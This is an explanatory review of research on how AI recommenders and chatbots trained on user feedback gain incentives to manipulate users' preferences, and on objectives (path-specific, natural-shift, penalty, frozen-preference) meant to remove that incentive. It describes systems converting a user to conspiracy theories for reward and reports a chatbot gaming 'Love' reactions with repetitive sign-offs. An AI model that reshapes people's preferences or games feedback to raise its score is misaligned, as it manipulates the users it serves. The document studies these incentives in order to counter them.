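# How Objectives Against Manipulation Depend on Models of Human Preference Change

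## Changing preferences and the incentive to change them

Developers train many AI systems to satisfy the people who use them. Companies tune recommender systems, which pick the next post or video, to collect clicks and viewing time, and they tune chatbots on people's ratings of the answers. Both methods measure satisfaction by people's own reactions, which works well enough as long as their preferences stay the same. But tastes and opinions change over the months, partly because of what these systems show people. A system scored on satisfaction can therefore do better either by giving people more of what they want or by changing what they want into something easier to supply. Researchers have proposed several objectives (rules for scoring a system's behaviour) that aim to prevent systems from improving their scores in the second way. All of these objectives depend on some model of how preferences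 arise and change, although nobody observes preferences directly.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons why some preferences would be easier to cater to than others. More content may exist for some tastes, and a strong taste for one kind of item can bring more engagement than a lukewarm one. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) adds that posts that stir up strong emotions may make a user's clicks easier to predict. These are arguments about incentives, and when Carroll and colleagues wrote, nobody had measured how much manipulation of this kind deployed recommenders produce.

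Preferences also change without manipulation. Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026), in *HorizonBench*, followed 160 people for 13 weeks and asked them to rate six preferences related to something they planned to do, once before the event and again two weeks later. After 17.5% of the 470 events that went ahead, between two and five of the six ratings had changed by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of that may be noise. Still, a system that held everyone's preferences fixed would itself be influencing people, and any account of influence has to compare the actual change with the change that would have happened anyway.

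### Rewards that depend on a changing person

A policy is the rule a system uses to pick its next action based on what it has observed. Each action brings a reward, which is a number, and training adjusts the policy to increase the sum of these rewards. The planning horizon is the number of steps included in that sum. A system with a horizon of one step, which researchers call myopic, picks the action with the highest immediate reward.

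The standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states of the world, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward function. The reward function is fixed, which is harmless in a game because the value of a win doesn't change from one day to the next.

With people, the reward has to come from their reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained a model to predict the chance that a user would give a chatbot's answer a heart-shaped "Love" reaction, then trained the chatbot to raise that predicted chance. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the live rate of Love reactions. In a live test, the most strongly optimised version drew 28% more of them. Too much optimisation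 also produced repetitive sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!", which attract Love reactions without helping users. The experiment gives no evidence that users' preferences changed. The reward model scored one answer at a time, so the chatbot had little incentive to influence what users might want later.

To describe the case where there is something to gain, one needs the notion of a preference state: everything about a person at a given moment that affects how they would judge what the system does. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, call it the cognitive state and count beliefs and moods in it as well as preferences proper, on the ground that present methods for learning rewards from feedback cannot pull these apart. They then put this state inside the decision process. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process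 consists of

- a set $S$ of world states and a set $A$ of actions, as before;
- a set $\Theta$ of preference states;
- a transition function $T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$, which gives the chances of the next world state and the next preference state together;
- a reward function $R_\theta$ for every preference state $\theta$ in $\Theta$.

The transition function now covers $\theta$ too, so the system's actions can change the person's preferences. The main difficulty is that each preference state has its own reward function. The same step may be highly valued under one preference state and hated under another, so "the best policy" is undefined until someone decides which reward function to apply at each step. Carroll and colleagues call the process normatively ambiguous when no single policy is best by all the reward functions a person could come to have.

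An obvious objective is to judge each step by the preferences the person has at that step and add up the results, $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$. Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward. A recommender that maximises clicks over a long period is doing something close to it, since each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. The objective also sounds respectful, because it leaves the judgement of each moment to the person living through it.

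### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hypothetical user, Bob. At each step, the system can either push conspiracy theories at him, which makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step, or do nothing, which lets him return to his natural state. Under Bob's original preferences, the reward is −100 for pushing conspiracy theories and 10 for doing nothing. Under his changed preferences, the reward is 100 for pushing them and −100 for doing nothing.

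Suppose the system starts with the original Bob and pushes at every step. The first push scores $-100$ because the original Bob judges it. The converted Bob judges every later push and gives each one 100. Over $H$ steps, the total is $-100 + 100(H-1) = 100H - 200$, compared with $10H$ for leaving him alone.

| Horizon in steps | Total if the system always pushes | Total if it does nothing |
|---|---|---|
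| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

The lines cross a little above two steps. If the horizon is three steps or longer, a system that maximises real-time reward converts Bob and keeps him converted. Over three steps, the original Bob would value the pushing at −300 if he could judge all of them, while the converted Bob would value it at +300. The real-time sum counts the first push as a loss, using the original Bob's preferences, and the other two as gains, using the converted Bob's.

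A sceptic can object that the numbers were chosen to produce this result. If conversion is really so terrible, the original Bob should have given it a larger penalty, one that grows with the horizon, and then the system would leave him alone. Carroll and colleagues answer that the converted Bob could raise his numbers in the same way, and the escalation would never end. They also point out that adding the numbers assumes a common scale, on which a point means the same to Bob before and after the change. Philosophers dispute that assumption, both for different people and for one person at different times, but the system adds up the numbers it gets either way.

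The example cannot establish that the influence is wrong. Carroll and colleagues give a second case with exactly the same structure and numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. She hates the nudges while she is tired, but once energised she is glad of them and wants more. Many readers who would protect Bob from the influence will hesitate about Diana, yet the two cases are mathematically identical, so a formula alone cannot distinguish help from manipulation. *Constructive Alignment (2026)* similarly argues that once a model includes preference change, alignment stays underdetermined until someone commits to which changes count as improvements. Most objectives against manipulation try to avoid that judgement by leaving open which preferences are good and trying to ensure that the system gains nothing by changing them.

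### When a system gains by influence

A system has an incentive to influence a person's preferences when changing them raises its score. Everitt and colleagues test for this with a diagram of causes and effects. An incentive is possible if and only if a chain of arrows runs from the system's decision through the person's opinions to the score. A recommender has such a chain because the posts it shows affect a person's opinions, which affect the clicks it is scored on.

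Carroll and colleagues use a different test. They say that an objective creates an incentive to change preferences when every policy that is optimal for it makes the person's preferences evolve differently than they would under a policy that always does nothing. This test is broader because it also counts side effects. For example, a recommender rewarded only for being random may well shift people's tastes without gaining anything from the shift, and the causal diagram would show no incentive. The two tests agree in Bob's case.

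Bob is safe at a horizon of two, and shortening the horizon does remove influence that takes many steps to carry out or to recoup the reward it gives up. But it doesn't remove influence that is rewarded immediately. In Carroll and colleagues' clickbait example, the user clicks today but trusts the recommendations less tomorrow, so a myopic system serves clickbait and a system with a longer horizon avoids it. Lengthening the horizon can encourage other kinds of influence. For a simple class of processes with two preference states and a permanent change between them, they prove that a long enough horizon always favours the change if the long-run average reward after it exceeds the best average available without it. The choice of horizon therefore affects which kinds of influence are rewarded, and no horizon is safe in general.

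### Preference dynamics learned without being asked for

This can happen even if no designer builds Bob's psychology into the system. Suppose the system learns by trial and error and stores only the total reward it can expect over three steps after each possible first action. That total is 100 for a push and 30 for doing nothing. If Bob's preferences could not change, a first push would give a reward of −100, and the best continuation, leaving him alone twice, would bring the total to −80. The difference between −80 and 100 is due entirely to the push's effect on Bob. A system with accurate reward estimates has therefore learned part of his preference dynamics (how his preferences change by themselves and in response to the system's actions), although no part of the system is labeled that way.

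Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a general result of this kind. They consider an agent that can pursue many different goals, each a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals, and whose success rate falls short of the best possible by at most a fraction $\delta$. From the agent's policy alone one can then work out the probability $P$ of any transition in its environment, with an error of at most

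$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a transition with probability 0.5 and a flawless agent that can handle 51 sub-goals in a row, the error is at most 0.1. An agent that can carry out longer plans must have a more accurate model. But Richens and colleagues prove that nothing about the transition probabilities can be inferred from the policy of an agent that aims only at the next state. If the environment contains a person, the transitions include changes in what that person wants.

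It is less clear how much of this carries over to real systems. The theorem assumes that the agent observes its environment completely, whereas preferences are hidden. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity (2026)* extends it to partially observed environments. A larger gap here is that the theorem concerns agents competent at a wide range of goals. A recommender with a single reward needs to learn only the facts about its users that are relevant to that reward. Even for a general agent, the bound allows large relative errors about rare transitions. The theorem therefore does not show that every click-maximiser contains a full model of its users.

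There is also evidence that a model can be generally competent with language without being good at inferring changed preferences. Li and colleagues gave 25 language models six months of simulated conversation in which a life event changed the user's preference, but the user never stated the new one. All 25 chose the outdated preference more often than they would have if their errors had been spread evenly across the wrong answers. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, since superseded, answered 52.8% of the five-option questions correctly. But the study tested inference from text, while the argument from Bob applies to systems that earn reward from users over time, which none of these models had done with the simulated users.

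If predicting behaviour well requires some information about how preferences change, one can train a model to predict behaviour and try to extract that information from it. Carroll and colleagues proposed this in 2022 as a way to check a recommender before it is deployed.

### Three ways to remove the incentive

Proposals for removing the gain from influencing preferences fall into three families. A counterfactual objective scores outcomes by the preferences the person would have had under a no-influence baseline, in which the system did nothing or followed a trusted default. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes one such objective. A penalty-based objective, used in the 2022 paper on recommenders, lowers the score when preferences shift outside the changes that the designers consider safe. A current-preference objective scores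 all future outcomes by the preferences the person has now. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyses this approach as "current-RF optimization" (RF stands for reward function).

Any of these objectives is easy to apply to Bob, because the example specifies both sets of preferences and the rule by which he moves from one to the other. Nobody has that information about a real person. The 2024 paper assumes throughout that the reward functions and their dynamics are known, though Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that in practice someone would have to learn them. Their sketch of how to do so starts from data in which the preference states are already visible. They rightly say that assuming full knowledge strengthens their argument, since the moral difficulty remains even then. But anyone who wants to build one of these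 objectives must first establish what the system needs to know about a person's preferences and how they change, and whether any amount of data about the person's behaviour can supply it.

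## What each type of objective needs to know about a person

For a real person, every term in an objective that refers to preferences has to come from a model. The model has three parts. The first is a choice model, the assumed link between a person's preferences at a moment and the choices they make at that moment. The second describes preference dynamics, where it is useful to separate how preferences would drift without the system from how they respond to what the system does. The third is specific to the individual, such as what this user liked before the first recommendation. The proposed objectives differ considerably in how much of this they need, and the difference is not always obvious from the formulas.

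### Scoring by the preferences a default would have left

Farquhar and colleagues divide the state of the world in two. The delicate state holds whatever is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, such as a person's political beliefs. Everything else belongs to the ordinary state. In the recommender they simulate, users' tastes are delicate but their loyalty (how often they come back) is not, because designers have no objection to a system that earns loyalty through good service. Someone has to decide which parts of the state count as delicate before any modelling starts, and data can't settle the question. Farquhar and colleagues call it a complicated ethical decision.

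Their objective relies on an idea from the theory of causation, the path-specific effect. An action can affect the outcome by several routes. A post may bring a click because it suits the user's taste, and more clicks later because it changes that taste. A path-specific effect counts only what travels along chosen routes and holds everything else as it would have been under a default action. Farquhar and colleagues cut the routes that lead from the system's actions, directly or through the ordinary state, into later preferences. Up to a constant, the score of an action $a$ is then

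$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\;\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a},\;a}$$

The subscripts are easiest to read from right to left. The system takes action $a$. The person's preferences $\mathbf{Z}$ have the values they would have had after the default action $\bar a$. From the next step on, the system follows the policy $\pi$. $\mathcal{U}$ is the total reward in this partly imaginary world. To define an incentive, Everitt and colleagues reverse this and consider how often a user would click on the default post if a different post had shaped the user's opinions. Their measure counts only the effect on the user's opinions, which is the one effect that the path-specific objective excludes.

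Preferences still affect behavior in the imaginary world, so the simulated user clicks, returns or leaves as someone with the baseline preferences would. Live clicks cannot serve as the reward because they come from the real user, whom the system may have changed. The designer therefore needs a choice model to predict what the baseline user would have clicked, but does not have to forecast how preferences would respond to the action under consideration, which saves considerable work.

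What remains is to fill in $\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a}$. The values must not depend on the action $a$ even indirectly, or the incentive to influence comes back. Farquhar and colleagues offer three ways to fill them in $n$ steps ahead, given the present preferences $z_t$ and the ordinary state $s_t$:

- from a trusted policy $\bar\pi$, by simulating how preferences would develop if the system followed it, $\bar z \sim p_{\bar\pi}(Z_{t+n}\mid s_t, z_t)$;
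- from an assumed drift rule that the designer writes down, $\bar z \sim \hat p(z_{t+n}\mid z_t, s_t)$;
- from the present state, which stays fixed, $\bar z = z_t$.

They consider the trusted policy the most principled choice and regard the other two as heuristics. It is also the most demanding, because the simulation must include how people respond to the system, though only to actions the trusted policy would take. All three are approximations, because no experiment can measure these effects beyond a single step without further assumptions.

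The choice matters even for Bob. Suppose the system meets him when he is already a conspiracy theorist, with three steps left. If it scores every step by his present preferences, pushing conspiracy theories at every step scores 300 and doing nothing scores −300, so it keeps him converted. If it instead uses the preferences he would have under a trusted policy of doing nothing, those are a conspiracy theorist's at the first step and his natural ones at the other two. The best plan is then to push once and stop, which scores $100 + 10 + 10 = 120$. Pushing at every step scores −100 and doing nothing scores −80.

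Either pushing or doing nothing can score higher at the second step, depending on the assumed drift rule. Let $q$ be the probability, according to the rule, that Bob would still be a conspiracy theorist by then if left alone. Pushing at that step has an expected score of $200q - 100$ and doing nothing has $10 - 110q$, so pushing scores higher if $q$ is above roughly 0.35. Watching Bob while the system pushes conspiracy theories at him does not reveal $q$.

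Farquhar and colleagues tried all three baselines in a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users become more interested in whatever they see. Their trusted policy recommended at random, their drift rule slightly strengthened each user's preference for their favourite topic at every step, and their fixed state was the users' initial tastes. All three baselines slowed the drift in tastes by similar amounts, with the random policy marginally ahead, and none made the recommendations much less accurate. That is encouraging for anyone who cannot simulate a whole platform. But the simulated users followed one simple rule that the researchers knew, so the experiment could not test how a designer would find such a rule. Tastes also drifted under a recommender that chose at random and so had no incentive to change them.

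### When the baseline begins

In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues write down a close relative, the natural-shifts objective:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\sum_{\theta} P(\theta_t=\theta\mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\; R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right]$$

Here $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of always doing nothing. The objective scores each step under every preference state $\theta$ and averages the scores, weighting each by the chance that the person would have been in that state at that step without the system.

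This baseline starts when the system does, whereas the baseline in the path-specific objective restarts from the present person at every decision. In Bob's case, the system replans after the first push, again finds him converted, judges the next step by his converted preferences and pushes again. Each plan includes stopping after one push, but the system never stops because it keeps replanning. Carroll and colleagues get the same result for the natural-shifts objective if the system replans at each step. Starting the baseline when the system starts avoids this, but the designer then needs to know what the person was like before the system arrived and how they would have developed since, which may be a period of years.

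The two objectives also differ in whose actions count. The natural-shifts objective takes its world states $s_t$ from what really happens, including what the person does after the system has changed them. If those actions affect the outcome, the designer has to forecast them, so the model must again include how the person responds to the system.

The designer also needs $R_\theta$ itself for every state that might occur under the baseline. Ordinary feedback does not supply it. As Carroll and colleagues point out, if people rate each step in the state they are in at the time, training never covers how they would judge the same step in another state. The original Bob's opinion of the tenth conspiracy video has to be extrapolated, because Bob is in a different state by the time he sees it.

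"Doing nothing" also needs a definition, because a feed has to show something. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues chose ordinary news as the default because a recommender based on upvotes would probably show it, though they admit this is somewhat arbitrary.

### Subtracting a cost for shifts

A penalty-based objective keeps the ordinary score and charges for influence. In the 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues describe a user's preferences at step $t$ by a vector $u_t$ and an item by a vector $x_t$, and take engagement to be the product $x_t^{\top}u_t$, which is largest when the two point the same way. Under a recommender with policy $\pi$, the user has preferences $u_t^{\pi}$ and picks the item $x_t^{\pi}$ from the list on offer. The designer also names some "safe shifts", a course of preferences $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ that seems trustworthy enough to compare against. The distance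 between the two courses is

$$D(u^{\pi},u^{\text{safe}})=\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[(x_t^{\pi})^{\top}u_t^{\pi}-(x_t^{\pi})^{\top}u_t^{\text{safe}}\right]$$

In their simulation, tastes and items are directions on a circle, and engagement is the cosine of the angle between them. Users' tastes start near 130 degrees. Suppose a recommender has shifted one user's taste to 270 degrees, and the user picks an item that matches it exactly, so engagement is 1. With the original taste, engagement with the same item would have been $\cos 140^\circ \approx -0.77$, so this step adds 1.77 to $D$.

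$D$ can be negative, so it is not strictly a distance. It also reflects a change only if the change affects engagement with items the user picks. If someone's politics shifted while they watched only cooking videos, $D$ could stay at zero.

The penalised objective is total engagement minus a weighted sum of such distances, one for each kind of safe shift. Carroll and colleagues use two kinds. One is no change from the initial preferences $u_0$. The other, which they call natural preference shifts, is the drift $u_t^{\text{rnd}}$ that would occur under a recommender that picks at random. Ideally they would use the drift of a user who could take in all content without a recommender choosing for them, but no such user exists to supply data.

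Because $D$ is a difference of engagement terms, the whole objective simplifies. Write $\hat r_t(u)$ for engagement with the chosen item as judged by preferences $u$, and $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ for the weights on the two penalties. Each step then contributes

$$(1-\nu_1-\nu_2)\,\hat r_t(u_t^{\pi})+\nu_1\,\hat r_t(u_0)+\nu_2\,\hat r_t(u_t^{\text{rnd}})$$

Carroll and colleagues' experiments weight the three terms equally ($\nu_1=\nu_2=1/3$). With $\nu_1=0$ and $\nu_2=1$, the objective ignores the user's actual preferences and becomes the natural-shifts objective, with a random recommender as the default. With $\nu_1=1$ and $\nu_2=0$, it scores everything by the initial preferences. With this measure of distance, the penalty-based family therefore lies between real-time reward and the other two families, and the weights determine where. If the weights add up to more than 1, the system scores higher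 the less its users like what they have picked.

The intermediate settings require the most knowledge about the user. The first term requires a forecast of how the user's preferences would respond to each policy the designer considers. The second requires the user's initial preferences, and the third requires knowing how those preferences would drift under random recommendations.

A choice model enters all three, since the user does the picking. Carroll and colleagues assume that

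$$P(x_t=x\mid s_t,u_t)\;\propto\;P(s_t=x)\,e^{\beta x^{\top}u_t}$$

where $s_t$ is now the list of items, $P(s_t=x)$ is an item's share of that list, and $\beta$ sets how consistently the user picks what they like best. In the simulation, $\beta$ peaks at 4 around 270 degrees and at only 1 around 80 degrees. Users near 270 degrees are therefore more predictable and engage more, which gives a recommender a reason to move them there. Carroll and colleagues regard assuming some choice model as almost a necessity, because with both the choice model and the dynamics unknown, inferring preferences from clicks seemed too difficult.

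The penalty also has to fit the individual user. Two users who both like conspiracy videos today may have arrived on the platform with quite different tastes, so assuming the same drift for both would make the penalty too large for one and too small for the other. Carroll and colleagues therefore use each user's later clicks to estimate their initial tastes, then predict how those tastes would change under the safe policy. The procedure recovers only initial tastes, not beliefs or other parts of a user's internal state that may also affect the drift.

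A penalty can create its own incentive. The user chooses the item in $\hat r_t(u_0)$ using their preferences at that time. A system scored only on initial preferences gains by keeping preferences from changing, so that the user keeps choosing what they initially liked. Carroll and colleagues warn about this and describe the weighted sum as a way to hedge between imperfect definitions of value.

The 2024 paper has a stricter version, which replaces the charge with a prohibition. Carroll and colleagues maximise real-time reward subject to

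$$P(\xi^{\theta}\mid\pi)=P(\xi^{\theta}\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})$$

where $\xi^{\theta}$ is the whole course of the person's preference states. Any departure from natural drift disqualifies a policy, whether or not it shows in engagement. To check a policy, the designer needs the full distribution on both sides of the equation, and a model that is right only on average won't do. Estimated distributions practically never match exactly, so someone would also have to choose a tolerance. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the only policy that passes is to do nothing. Bob is safe, and Diana never gets a nudge from her personal trainer.

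### Scoring by the preferences a person has now

Holding a person's present preferences fixed seems to avoid this modelling. Everitt and colleagues propose training a separate model of the user's preferences, freezing it, and rewarding the recommender for the clicks the model predicts instead of the clicks it actually gets. The recommender then gains nothing by changing the user's opinions, because the predictions stay the same. Farquhar and colleagues show that this method, which includes no forecast of how preferences drift, is equivalent to their fixed-state baseline.

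The frozen model does have to be right about what the user likes now, and past clicks are evidence of past preferences. In the kind of model that Carroll and colleagues used in 2022, the estimate after each click is

$$P(u_t\mid\text{history to }t)\;\propto\;P(x_t\mid s_t,u_t)\;P(u_t\mid\text{history to }t-1)$$

The first factor is the choice model. The second carries the previous estimate forward to the present, which requires preference dynamics. A designer who leaves out the dynamics treats clicks from last year and from yesterday as equally good evidence of what the person prefers today.

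Everitt and colleagues also caution that the model must predict whether the user would click if they still held their original opinions, unaffected by earlier posts. Otherwise the recommender earns reward for influence already reflected in the training data. They suggest predicting how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it individually. This removes the effect of the posts just before it in the feed, but not the effect of months on the platform on the user's tastes.

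Preference dynamics also matter when the person's own actions affect the outcome. In Everitt and colleagues' design those actions have no effect, since the score depends only on the posts and the frozen model. But people judge many assistants by results that they themselves help to produce. The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues illustrates this with a thought experiment based on Overcooked, a video game in which players cook and serve soup together. A robot has to satisfy its human partner's initial preferences as fully as possible over the whole game. The human cares about the score and about which job they do, and they come to like each job more with practice. A number $\theta$ between 0 and 1 measures how much they like delivering onions rather than plates. Every onion they deliver moves $\theta$ halfway to 1, and every plate halves it.

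At the start, $\theta$ is 0. If the human passes the onions and drops one in a pot, $\theta$ rises to ½, and they will then want to spend more of the game on onions, which have no value under their initial preferences. The robot therefore does best to block them from reaching the onions. It always evaluates outcomes by the initial preferences, but it cannot find this plan without knowing how the human's preferences would change and what the human would do afterwards. It also has an incentive to influence the human, in this case to prevent a change in preferences.

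"Now" can mean the start of the interaction or the latest step. Farquhar and colleagues' toy example shows what happens when the system updates its reading. An agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent could knock them into the river. The person's position is the delicate state. When the calculation fixes that position at "on the path", the short way earns nothing, so the agent goes the long way round. Farquhar and colleagues then made the agent act at random a tenth of the time. When it knocked the person into the river by accident, it updated the position and took the short way. They consider this often desirable, because an agent should be able to react to changes in its surroundings. With preferences, the same updating would let a system follow a user who has taken up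 a new hobby, but it would also let the system benefit from any change it had caused by accident.

A frozen objective does not depend on how the person will later feel about the result. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man, also called Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who would hate being one. If an assistant scores everything by Derek's present preferences, its best policy is to talk him into poetry and keep him at it, even though the later Derek would rate every step at −10. The natural-shifts objective leads to the same policy, since Derek would have kept his ambition if left alone. Neither objective requires predicting that he would be miserable, though most people advising him would want to know that.

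### What a short horizon removes

Drift and response describe the future, so a designer who plans only one step ahead can sometimes do without models of either. If the person judges each step with the preferences they had just before it, then real-time reward, frozen present preferences and the path-specific objective all reduce to the same score, $R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$. The designer still needs a choice model and an up-to-date estimate of the individual's preferences. The shift penalties compare the present with the past, so they also require the user's initial preferences and an estimate of where natural drift would have taken those preferences by now.

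In practice, a step may change a person's preferences before they judge it. Everitt and colleagues' recommender makes a single decision, but their diagram still has a chain from posts through opinions to clicks, because a batch of posts can change the user's opinions before they click. A one-step system can also maximise a long-term measure. Carroll and colleagues discuss recommenders that pick the video with the highest predicted watch time for the whole session, as YouTube's did in 2016. That prediction covers everything the user does after the video, including anything they do because the video changed them. Repeatedly deploying the system, collecting data and retraining it amounts to a standard method of long-horizon optimisation and, with accurate enough predictions, ends at the policy that such optimisation would produce. Carroll and colleagues add that real platforms keep changing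 and also filter and re-rank their content, so nobody knows how far this process goes in practice.

The 2022 simulation by Carroll and colleagues illustrates the effect the horizon can have. They trained four recommenders directly on the simulated users and added up engagement over each run, evaluated under three sets of preferences.

| Recommender | Actual preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
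|---|---|---|---|
| One step, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| One step, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the one-step recommender did less damage than the long-horizon one, though it still pushed users in the same direction. With a penalty, the long-horizon recommender did less damage and stayed much closer to both kinds of safe shift. A penalty deters a shift only if the system plans far enough ahead to take the penalty into account. Shortening the horizon therefore reduces what the designer has to know but weakens the penalty. Because Carroll and colleagues built the simulation so that a long-horizon system would gain from manipulation, the sizes of these effects are weak evidence about real platforms.

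The table below lists what each objective needs to know about a person at a horizon of many steps. It leaves out the dynamics needed to infer someone's preferences from past behaviour, which any of these objectives can require. It also assumes that two people in the same preference state would change in the same way, as Carroll and colleagues (2024) do when they sketch how to learn the dynamics. If people differ in susceptibility (how far a given influence moves them), every forecast of a person's response also requires knowing their susceptibility.

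| Objective | Choice model | Drift without the system | Response to the system | Facts about the individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-specific, trusted policy | For the baseline person's choices | Yes, from now on | Only to the trusted policy's actions | Present preferences |
| Path-specific, assumed drift rule | For the baseline person's choices | Yes, written by the designer | No | Present preferences |
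| Natural-shifts | For the real person's choices | Yes, since the system began | Where the person's actions affect the outcome | Preferences before the system began |
| Shift penalty, initial preferences as safe | For the real person's choices | No | Yes | Initial and present preferences |
| Shift penalty, random-recommender drift as safe | For the real person's choices | Yes, under random recommendations | Yes | Initial and present preferences |
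| Constrained to natural drift | For the real person's choices | Yes, the full distribution | Yes, the full distribution | Preferences before the system began |
| Frozen present preferences | For choices under the frozen preferences | No | Where the person's actions affect the outcome | Present preferences |

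## How a model of preference change is learned from behaviour

A designer can get a model of preference dynamics by writing down a rule, usually one borrowed from psychology or from research on how opinions spread, or by fitting a model to data. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) reviews both approaches and places the 2022 paper by Carroll and colleagues in the second. The Carroll paper is the most fully worked example of learning preference dynamics from the records a recommender already keeps of the items it showed and the items people picked. The method doesn't require observing people's preferences or asking about them, but it does require an assumed choice model.

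### From clicks to a belief about preferences

For each user, the data consist of slates $s_0,\dots,s_T$ (the lists of items shown) and choices $x_0,\dots,x_T$, recorded while the platform ran some earlier policy. Carroll and colleagues treat the user as a hidden Markov process. The user's unobserved internal state produces the choices, and it changes at each step depending on its previous value and the latest slate. Preferences $u_t$ are one part of this state. The method doesn't explicitly represent the rest, which might include moods or expectations about the feed.

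Training repeats three steps:

1. A neural network reads the slates and choices up to step $t$ and outputs a belief about the user's next preferences, meaning a probability for each preference they might have.
2. The assumed choice model turns this belief into a prediction for the next slate:

$$P(x_{t+1}\mid s_{0:t+1},x_{0:t})=\sum_{u_{t+1}}P(x_{t+1}\mid u_{t+1},s_{t+1})\,P(u_{t+1}\mid s_{0:t},x_{0:t})$$

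3. The training procedure compares the prediction with the item the user really picked and adjusts the network to make that item more probable.

The choice model stays fixed, so the network can improve its predictions only by improving its beliefs about preferences. To do that, it has to learn how preferences depend on what a person has seen and chosen.

The network's belief about a user's tastes depends on both the clicks and the designer's assumption about how closely choices follow tastes. Suppose a slate is half cooking and half politics, and that these point in opposite directions in the space of tastes. Under the exponential choice model with $\beta=1$, a cooking fan picks cooking with probability 0.88 and a politics fan picks it with probability 0.12. If users with a certain history pick cooking 70% of the time, the network fits this by assigning a probability of 0.76 to a taste for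 cooking, since $0.76\times0.88+0.24\times0.12\approx0.70$. If the designer had assumed $\beta=4$, under which people almost never pick against their taste, the same clicks would have led to a probability of 0.70.

### Simulating a recommender nobody has deployed

The trained network can forecast how an existing user's preferences would change under a new policy. It reads the user's real history and predicts a probability distribution over their next preferences. The new policy picks a slate, and the simulation draws a choice at random from the predicted probabilities. The simulation adds the slate and the choice to the history as if they were real, then repeats these steps until the chosen horizon. Averaging over many runs gives a distribution of future preferences. If the simulation starts with no history, it forecasts how preferences would drift across the whole user base.

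After a few steps, a simulated history may contain sequences of slates that no real user ever saw, because the old policy would not have shown them. The forecast then depends on how well the network generalises to such sequences. Carroll and colleagues hope that real platforms have run enough different policies for the data to cover most of what a new policy would do.

Forecasts of this kind start from someone the old policy may already have changed. To find out what a user would have been like without that influence, the simulation has to start earlier, and no data show the same user living through two histories. Carroll and colleagues split the problem between two more networks. The first infers initial preferences from later behaviour. It learns to predict a user's first choice from everything that came afterwards, and Bayes' rule then adds the evidence of the first choice itself:

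$$P(u_0\mid x_{0:T},s_{0:T})\;\propto\;P(x_0\mid s_0,u_0)\;P(u_0\mid x_{1:T},s_{1:T})$$

The second network takes this belief as an extra input and learns to reconstruct the user's real history. Once trained, it can start from the same initial preferences and simulate a different policy from the first step.

When a penalised recommender is trained, all of these networks are used together to compute the penalty at every step of a simulated user's life. Carroll and colleagues' random recommender always shows the same even mix of content, so a network can learn to output the drift under random recommendations directly, without simulating any choices.

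### The test on simulated users

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, because checking estimates of preferences requires knowing the true ones. They adapted the users' dynamics from a theory of chosen preferences that the economists Bernheim and colleagues published in 2021. In this version, people lean towards tastes that would be convenient to have. At each step, a user considers the content they expect to see and compares how much engagement it would bring under a new taste with how much it would bring under their present one. They expect future slates to be an exaggerated copy of the last one. If one kind of item took up twice as much of the slate as another, they expect to see it eight times as often. A recommender can therefore make a taste convenient by filling the feed with matching content.

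The data consisted of 10,000 simulated histories of ten steps each, 7,500 of which were used for training. In half of them, the recommender chose at random among slates that each concentrated on one kind of content. In the other half, it showed an even mix of all kinds of content 80% of the time and one of the concentrated slates the rest of the time.

Carroll and colleagues compared the learned model with an oracle that knows the true dynamics. The oracle still has to infer preferences from choices, but its inference is exact, so no method could do better on average. The learned model predicted users' initial and next preferences almost as well as the oracle. It was somewhat less accurate at predicting what users would have preferred under random recommendations. Errors in the estimated initial preferences carry forward into these predictions, and the network never saw this recommendation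 policy in training. Across the population, the model's forecast of how preferences would drift under random recommendations looked similar to the actual drift of 1,000 users.

They also repeated the estimation with a wrong choice model, changing how consistently users with different tastes were assumed to pick what they like. The estimates stayed close to the oracle's but got worse as the assumption moved further from the truth. The wrong choice model also predicted held-out clicks less well. Clicks are visible for real users too, so a designer could compare several choice models and keep the one that predicts best. But this can't be relied on in general, because in the cooking example both values of $\beta$ fit the clicks equally well. The trial also changed only the values of $\beta$ and kept the true exponential form.

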